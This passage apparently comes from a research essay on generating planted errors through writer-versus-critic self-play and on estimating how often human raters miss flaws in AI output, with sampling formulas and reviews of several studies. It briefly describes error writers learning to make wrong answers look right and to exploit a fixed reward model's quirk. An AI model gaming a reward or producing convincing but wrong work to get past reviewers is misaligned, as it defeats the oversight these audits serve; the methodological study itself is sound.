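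Even these errors were easy to catch when the reviewer solved the problem first. Zhou had Qwen3-4B write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review, and it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. When the prompt only told it to recompute the result, it accepted 71.9%. The writer had learned to make answers look right, which does little against a reviewer that already has its own answer, provided the reviewer can solve the problem. On programming tasks, the same method helped larger reviewers but made a very small one worse, because most of the small one's own solutions were wrong.

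In SPC, the writer's errors quickly became easier for the critic to detect. The original critic missed 32.5% of one writer's errors, while the round 1 critic missed 13.2% of errors from the same writer, even though it had trained only on errors from that writer's predecessor.

Training clearly improved the yield. Before it, 21.5% of the altered steps were confirmed errors and the original critic missed 20.6% of those, so about one altered step in 23 would have survived a filter based on that critic. After two rounds, the figures were 33.6% and 30.3%, so about one in ten would have survived.

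### Training against a frozen writer

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) compares error writers that learn with error writers that do not. In its game, one role alters a short passage in a correct piece of reasoning, and the other has to continue from there and reach the right answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on two tests. The first tests recovery from errors written by GPT-5. The second is a separate benchmark in which a model has to locate and explain the first mistake in a solution.

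| Error writer used in training | Recovered from GPT-5's errors | Located and explained the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen | 33.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, frozen | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, learning | 81.2% | 59.3% |

The order was the same for three other models. Letting the small writer learn made a large difference, and the detector's resulting skill carried over to errors from a writer it had not trained against. But GPT-5, which did not adapt, was nearly as good a training partner. The writer's ability therefore seems to matter more than whether it adapts, and training the two against each other may mainly be a way to make a small model a capable writer.

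### From planted errors to natural ones

A detector's skill tends to weaken as the errors move away from its training data. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to write tests that expose faulty repairs to software. The training faults came from fixed rules and a frozen model, along with the trained model's own failed repairs. The finished model's tests rejected:

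- 91% of faults made by rules used in training
- 84% of faults made by new rules
- 79% of faults from a model excluded from training
- 74% of natural errors, meaning failed repairs by other models

The last figure was 12 points higher than before this stage of training, so learning from planted faults did help with natural errors. But testing the model only on familiar faults would have given a miss rate of 9%, compared with 26% on natural errors.

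Co-training could widen this gap, because a writer isn't trained to imitate natural errors unless its reward depends on it. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes how a bug writer can drift towards bugs that fail the tests but look unrealistic. Its method rewards bugs that resemble a small reference set and mixes reference bugs into the repairer's training. Compared with ordinary self-play, the repairer fixed 11 percentage points more of the bugs written by language models and 3.4 points more of those that originated with people.

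### Why self-correction is a different task

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict all this. They inserted errors into worked solutions of multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles, followed each error with an admission of the mistake and the correct step, and trained three small models on the result. The models learned to recognise inserted errors but often failed to recognise natural ones. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

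The natural errors came from a twin of each model, trained on the same tasks without inserted errors. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of inserted errors and 8% of its twin's errors. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of inserted errors and 20% of its twin's.

Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 errors from their generator for each of 100 natural ones, and for Gemma the exact natural error turned up in 99% of cases, so poor imitation does not explain the multiplication result. They conclude that the context of an error matters. A natural error occurs where the model assigns the wrong step a high probability, while an inserted error can appear anywhere. Even when the Qwen model detected a natural error in multiplication, it often failed to correct it, sometimes by repeating the same wrong step.

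A detector reviewing another model's work, by contrast, doesn't have to continue the solution, and it may not rate a wrong step as plausible even if the model that wrote it did. Wu and colleagues also used a fixed generator and no opponent, so they did not test co-training. Their result still suggests caution about using a critic to review its own output or that of a closely related model.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap after adversarial training. Their trained Qwen3-4B recovered from 81.2% of GPT-5's planted errors, but when asked to revise its own wrong answers, it corrected only 9.3%, up from 2.3%. Those answers came from questions that were too hard for it, so some of the gap is unrelated to noticing errors.

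### Which survivors can serve as a test

The errors that survive the game should not be used to test the critic that trained in it, or any model later trained on those errors. The score would partly measure the model's familiarity with one error writer's habits. The same problem arises once a set of errors is public, as the Hide and Seek errors are, because developers can add it to their training data.

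Errors that get past the detector can be used to test other reviewers if the experimenter stops the training first. The experimenter then has the trained writer produce new errors on new problems, uses a check that played no part in the training to confirm that they are errors, and measures their difficulty with held-out detectors from other model families. Ranking the reviewers on a sample of natural errors as well would show whether the ranking depends on the writer's style.

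Errors collected during training rarely meet these conditions. The writer and detector change each round, so errors with a 30% miss rate in round 1 differ in difficulty from errors with the same miss rate in round 3. To track progress, an experimenter can save a fixed batch of errors from every round and run each new critic on all the saved batches.

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) also reports that its generator's output became less varied over successive rounds. If a thousand errors that pass the filter all rely on the same trick, they may still help a critic learn to catch it, but a test built from them measures little beyond that skill.

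None of these games used people as detectors, so a long contest between two models gives little evidence about whether the errors that get past the detector are hard for human raters to catch. Hurried raters may well miss them if the writer has learned to make answers look right, but may catch nearly all of them if it has learned to exploit a quirk of its opponent, as the writer with the fixed reward model did.

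## Estimating how often human raters miss flaws from a filtered set

Suppose human raters review the 400 errors that the critic missed in the two-type pool of arithmetic slips and misread requests. They catch 66.25% of them and miss about 34%. An experimenter could report that figure as the rate at which raters overlook flaws, but readers might take it for any of these:

- the miss rate on the survivors, which is 34%
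- the miss rate on the unfiltered pool, which is 45%
- the miss rate on natural errors, which would be 54% if four in five natural errors were slips and raters found them exactly as hard to spot as planted slips

Developers who audit their raters usually care most about natural errors. Standard sampling methods can estimate the raters' miss rate on the whole pool from the errors that survived the filter. Estimating their miss rate on natural errors is harder because it depends on how models fail in ordinary use, and the pool contains no information about that.

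### Why survivors can't stand in for the pool

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. This works only if everyone had some chance of entering the sample. If a filter discards every error the critic catches, the finished set contains none of those errors, so reweighting can't correct for their absence.

Weighting the survivors gives the correct detection rate in this example only because the example assumes that people find the slips the critic caught exactly as hard to spot as the slips it missed. The pool has 500 slips and 500 misread requests, of which 50 slips and 350 misread requests survive. Counting each surviving slip ten times and each surviving misread request 1.43 times gives the correct rate of 55%.

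Suppose instead that raters catch 60% of the slips the critic caught and still catch 40% of those it missed. Their detection rate on the whole pool is now 64%, but the same weights still give 55%, because the survivors and the raters' results on them haven't changed. No calculation that uses only the survivors can be right for both pools.

Raters catch 265 of the 400 surviving errors, so their detection rate on all 1,000 errors must lie between 26.5%, if they would catch none of the 600 discarded errors, and 86.5%, if they would catch all of them. The width of this range equals the share of errors that the filter discards, so with a critic that catches 95% of the errors, it would be 95 percentage points wide. Collecting more ratings of the surviving errors would not narrow it.

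In this pool, people catch only 47.5% of the discarded errors, because most of them are slips. It would therefore be wrong to narrow the range by assuming that errors the critic caught are also easier for people.

### Rating a sample of the discarded errors

The remedy is to save the discarded rewrites, draw a random sample of them and mix it into the raters' queue with the survivors. The experimenter then weights each group's detection rate by its share of the pool:

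0.4 × 66.25% + 0.6 × 47.5% = 55%

If k is the share kept, and raters give n₁ ratings to kept errors and n₂ to discarded ones, with detection rates D₁ and D₂, the standard error is:

√( k² · D₁(1 − D₁)/n₁ + (1 − k)² · D₂(1 − D₂)/n₂ )

With 100 ratings from each group, the standard error of the estimate for the pool is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 62%. A random sample of 200 errors from the whole pool would give an equally precise estimate for the pool, but a less precise one for the survivors, because only about 80 of the 200 would be survivors.

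Splitting ratings evenly between discarded and surviving errors is close to ideal when the filter keeps 40% of the errors. If it keeps 5%, the discarded errors should get nearly all of the ratings because they make up nearly all of the pool. With detection rates near 50%, an even split of 200 ratings would give a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, while 190 ratings of discarded errors and 10 of survivors would give 3.5.

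These figures hold only if every rating is independent. In practice, a few raters each review many errors, and some are more careful than others. If ten raters each review 20 errors and the correlation between one rater's results is 0.05, the standard error rises from 3.5 points to about 5. Recruiting more raters therefore reduces the standard error more than giving the same raters longer lists.

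Experts should also check that the errors in both groups are valid, because invalid rewrites are concentrated among the survivors. If the experts reject 40 of the 400 survivors and none of the discarded errors, the survivors' share of the pool falls from 40% to 37.5%.

Ebadian and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to estimate how many of their tampered experiment proposals were valid. Human validators reviewed a sample drawn separately from different groups of items, and the researchers weighted the results to match the benchmark. They estimated that 86% of the benchmark's items were valid (95% confidence interval: 81% to 91%).

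### Letting a few caught errors through

The experimenter can also build the sampling into the filter. The filter might keep every error the critic misses and keep each error the critic catches with a probability of 10%. This would keep about 460 errors from the two-type pool, including about 60 that the critic caught.

Raters would catch about 64% of this set. To recover the figure for the pool, the experimenter uses inverse-probability weighting, in which each error counts as one divided by its chance of being kept:

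estimated detection rate = Σ x(i)/π(i) ÷ Σ 1/π(i)

Here π(i) is the probability that the filter keeps error i given the critic's actual verdict, and x(i) is 1 if the rater catches the error and 0 otherwise. Errors the critic missed count once, and those it caught count ten times. The estimate is again 55%.

This makes the set easier to share, because other researchers need only the set and each item's probability. But a few heavily weighted items dominate the result. With one rating for each of the 460 errors, the standard error is about 4.0 points, which is larger than with 200 ratings split evenly between the two groups. If the filter kept only 1% of the caught errors, about six would remain, each with a weight of 100, and the standard error would exceed 12 points.

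The probability that an error enters the set should come from a random draw that the experimenter controls, not from the critic's inconsistency. To use the critic's inconsistency, the experimenter would have to estimate each error's chance of surviving a run. An error that the critic catches in 80% of runs has a 20% chance of surviving one, so its weight would be 5. An error caught in 99% of runs would have a weight of 100. The critic could easily catch either error in five fresh runs out of five, so those runs wouldn't show which weight to use. Errors that the critic always catches would never enter the set.

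### How common the errors are

People miss fewer errors when errors are common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied the share of positive cases in the material people labelled. As that share rose, people missed fewer positives and raised more false alarms. In one of its studies, the average miss rate was above 50% when 10% of cases were positive, and the average false alarm rate was above 50% when 90% were.

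Combining several people's judgments lowered both error rates in almost every condition, but not in those two, since a majority vote helps only if most voters tend to be right.

An audit in which half of the answers contain planted errors could therefore underestimate how often raters miss errors in ordinary work, where far fewer answers may be wrong. Weighting the answers afterwards can't correct this, because the mix of answers changes how people judge each one. The experimenter has to hide the planted errors among ordinary outputs at a realistic rate. If 5% of the answers in the queue contain planted errors, getting 200 ratings of them takes 4,000 reviews. The other 3,800 reviews provide a precise false alarm rate, provided those answers are correct.

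### From planted errors to natural ones

Even a perfect estimate for the pool describes only the errors that one model wrote from one prompt. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, distinguish three ways in which errors enter a test:

- Natural errors appear while a model does its intended task, and annotators find them afterwards.
- Semi-natural errors are also a model's own mistakes, but the researchers provoke them, for example by withholding a document needed to answer the question.
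- Synthetic errors come from the researchers' procedure, such as altering a correct text.

Belikova and Rykov argue that synthetic tests, which include tests with planted errors, let researchers control which errors appear and how often. But they also argue that the mix of errors may reflect the procedure used to create them, so good performance on these tests may not carry over to natural failures. Their experiment compares ways of scoring an error's location, so it does not measure how much performance differs between synthetic and natural errors.

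The semi-natural approach is a useful compromise for auditing raters. A model that lacks a document will make its own mistakes in its own style, and the experimenter can check its answer against the document. The resulting set would still contain too many errors caused by missing information.

Rewriting correct outputs also creates a gap between planted and natural errors, because the planted ones occur on problems that a model can solve, while natural ones occur on problems where it fails. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) had 917 programming students work with both kinds. The students described a task to GPT-4o mini, which wrote the code. If the code failed hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the same model wrote five faulty versions, and the student usually received the first that ran but failed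 the tests.

When the first code a student received had an injected bug, the student's next step solved the problem 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a natural bug. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters for injected bugs and 24 for natural ones. Many natural bugs came from students' own unclear descriptions of the task, and a small edit to the code could not fix these bugs.

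The two kinds of bug were also unevenly spread over the tasks. On the task that students solved least often, 93% of first replies contained a natural bug and 4% an injected one. The uneven spread can't explain the whole difference, because injected bugs were easier to resolve within each of the four tasks with enough data. Pădurean and colleagues still warn against reading the result as a comparison of difficulty, since an injected bug appears only after the model has produced correct code. The students also saw which tests had failed, so the study measured whether people can repair an error, not whether they notice it.

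Other comparisons conflict, so there is no general way to convert the miss rate for planted errors into the rate for natural ones. In the CriticGPT project, people found inserted bugs harder to catch than natural ones, while in RTLReviewBench, AI reviewers missed about three times as many of the models' own bugs as synthetic ones.

### Same ranking, different scores

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested models on faults injected into data pipelines and on real incidents from public repositories. The model saw a symptom, such as a wrong revenue figure on a dashboard, and had to find the data table or query that caused it. The table gives the share of causes each model found in two separate comparisons, the first with 10 real incidents and the second with 40.

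| Comparison | Model | Injected faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| First | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| First | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The three models ranked in the same order both times. This is weak evidence that rankings carry over, because two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six, and models of such different strength would probably keep their order on most tests.

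The scores on injected faults did not carry over to the real incidents, where GPT-5.6 Sol did much better and DeepSeek V4 Flash did much worse. An experimenter could not have predicted even the direction of the change from the first scores alone.

The first comparison also found no overlap between the types of fault. Nearly all of the real incidents were queries that ran without an error message but did not do what their author intended, while the injected faults were structural problems such as duplicated records and wrong joins. It would otherwise be sensible to measure the detection rate for each type of planted error and weight the rates by how common each type is among natural errors, but this cannot work when none of the planted errors are of the natural type. The filtered set has the same problem, because it contains none of the discarded errors.

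Where the types do overlap, the correction still assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to find. Results from *To Err Is Human* show how much this assumption affects the estimate. Its AI checker found 60% of the planted mistakes, from 54% of faulty cross-references to 67% of faulty formulas. In 60 published papers, it found 263 mistakes that people confirmed. Those papers contain about 440 mistakes if the checker also finds 60% of natural ones, about 660 if it finds 40%, and about 330 if it finds 80%. *To Err Is Human* says only that its counts may be conservative, which is a safer conclusion than any of these totals.

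### Measuring natural misses directly

The experimenter can avoid the conversion by having experts recheck a random sample of ordinary outputs that raters approved. Suppose raters review 1,000 outputs and reject 100, of which experts confirm that 80 are wrong. The experts then recheck 100 of the 900 approved outputs and find five wrong. At that rate, about 45 of the 900 are wrong, so the raters missed about 45 of 125 wrong outputs, or 36%.

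This estimate is very uncertain. Five errors in 100 outputs is compatible with a true share from 1.6% to 11.3%, which would put the miss rate between 16% and 56%. The experts will also overlook some errors, which makes the estimate too low. Studying natural errors takes a lot of expert time because most of the work the experts check is correct.

A good compromise is to use many planted errors for comparisons and a smaller recheck of this kind to check whether the overall miss rate is plausible. If raters miss 45% of the planted errors and the recheck gives a range of 16% to 56%, the two results are compatible. If the recheck gives 70% to 90%, the planted errors are probably too easy or too common in the queue.

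### Experiments in which people faced known flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Labelers wrote an honest summary of some aspect of a long text, then a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Other labelers looked for flaws, either alone or with eight critiques written by a model. The labelers who had written the misleading summaries checked whether anyone had found the intended flaw.

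Labelers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques (each with a standard error of 5 percentage points). They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so they may have missed some flaws because they never read the relevant passage.

The labelers also reviewed summaries that a model had written normally. Working alone, they criticised 54% of these, and with help they criticised 78%. Nobody had a full list of the flaws, so these figures don't give a miss rate. If every criticism was valid, labelers working alone overlooked every flaw in at least 31% of the faulty summaries. But the researchers accepted only 71% to 73% of the criticisms of the misleading summaries, so this minimum is uncertain.

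*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested people with much more expertise. PhD-level specialists checked claims in research reports that AI systems had written in answer to the specialists' own questions. The researchers already knew whether a quarter of the claims were correct. Four in five of these contained an error based on mistakes seen in real reports, such as a misattributed source or an overgeneralized conclusion. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and their full pay depended on passing them, yet they judged only 60.8% of the known claims correctly.

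That figure measures accuracy across all the known claims, so it doesn't show what share of the errors the specialists caught. Someone who called every known claim unsupported would have scored 80%. The specialists caught between 51% of the errors, if they judged every correct claim correctly, and 76%, if they judged every correct claim incorrectly. Separate rates for errors and correct claims would have been more informative. After four rounds in which the specialists judged evidence submitted by AI systems that disagreed with the existing labels, accuracy on the known claims reached 90.9%.

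*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did report separate rates. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated educational videos from 1 to 5, then saw an AI judge's scores and comments and said how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of 80 unmodified ones close to the reference score. They caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. But they often left their own ratings unchanged after noticing a problem. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was planted and 17% where it was correct. An audit should therefore count a catch by the action that matters in practice, which is a revised rating if the developer uses only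 the final rating.

Dong and colleagues originally altered 34 scores but dropped eight, either because the experts did not clearly agree or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out an important way in which people miss errors. One of the videos placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

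The largest effect comes from medicine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists still gave the right rating.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
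|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Raters who have seen a model give ten good answers may check the eleventh less carefully, so a planted error's position in the queue can affect the miss rate. A queue that begins with ordinary work and then mixes in errors at random would be closer to normal conditions than one that starts with errors.

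People can also follow a model's natural errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. Showing people the model's two leading answers clearly raised their accuracy where the model was right, but produced no meaningful gain where it was wrong. These questions were selected partly by a model's uncertainty, so they are closer to a filtered set than those in the other experiments.

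Asking raters how sure they are would not replace any of these measurements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific problem.

The results vary too much to give a default miss rate. People missed 73% of the flaws in the misleading summaries, between 24% and 49% of those in the research reports, and 56% of the altered scores. The tasks, the raters and the definition of a catch all differed. None of these experiments filtered for planted errors that a critic model had missed, so they also don't show whether such a filter would have raised or lowered the miss rates.

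### Which additions answer which question

| Addition to the filtered set | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Several unlike detectors | Are the errors hard for more than one kind of model? |
| A held-out detector | How much of the difficulty carries over to a model that did not select the errors? |
| Graded tiers | How does the raters' miss rate change with difficulty? |
| Unmodified controls | Do raters who catch more errors also reject more correct work? |
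| Published discard counts | How much of the pool do the survivors represent? |
| A rated sample of discarded errors | How often do raters miss errors in the whole pool? |
| Natural errors | Do the results hold for mistakes that models make in ordinary use? |

Extra detectors and held-out detectors only provide information about models, so they can't replace a pilot with human raters.

Graded tiers can show how often raters miss flaws across the whole pool if the easiest tier includes the errors that every detector caught. The experimenter weights the raters' miss rate in each tier by the tier's size. Without those errors, the tiers cover only part of the pool, however finely they divide it.

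Discard counts alone leave a wide range of possible human detection rates. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 kept about 7% of the errors it had written, so even if we knew exactly how often people detect those, the detection rate for all the errors could lie in a range about 93 percentage points wide. Publishing the discarded errors too would let anyone narrow this range by having people rate a sample of them.

Rating the discarded errors is probably the best next step for an experimenter who already has a filtered set and unmodified controls. The errors already exist, and 100 extra ratings are enough for a useful estimate. Litvak released the errors, model outputs and experiment log, but notes that nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the mistakes in real papers. Finding out would take much more work.

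### When the filtered set is enough

Some questions don't require the miss rate for the pool. An experimenter who wants to know whether a critic's comments help people find hard errors can randomly assign raters to work with or without the comments and give both groups the same filtered set. The increase from 27% to 45% that Saunders and colleagues reported is a result of this kind, and it is informative even though their misleading summaries were not a representative sample.

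The size of a difference between two groups of raters, when measured on the filtered set, applies only to the errors that the critic missed. Suppose one training course raises people's detection rate on arithmetic slips from 40% to 60%, and another raises it on misread requests from 70% to 90%. Each course adds 10 points on the unfiltered pool of both types. On the errors that the critic missed, the arithmetic course adds only 2.5 points and the other adds 17.5. With 400 ratings per group, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, so the experimenter would probably conclude that the arithmetic course had no effect.

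If one group is better at catching slips and the other at catching misread requests, the filter can also change which group scores higher. Reporting the results by type of error shows this, provided enough errors of each type remain after filtering.

A filtered set is also enough for finding blind spots. If experts confirm an error that nearly all of a group of raters missed, the developer can use that finding without knowing how common such errors are. The mistake about DNA could justify adding a biologist to the panel, even though a single example doesn't show how many other mistakes the experts missed.
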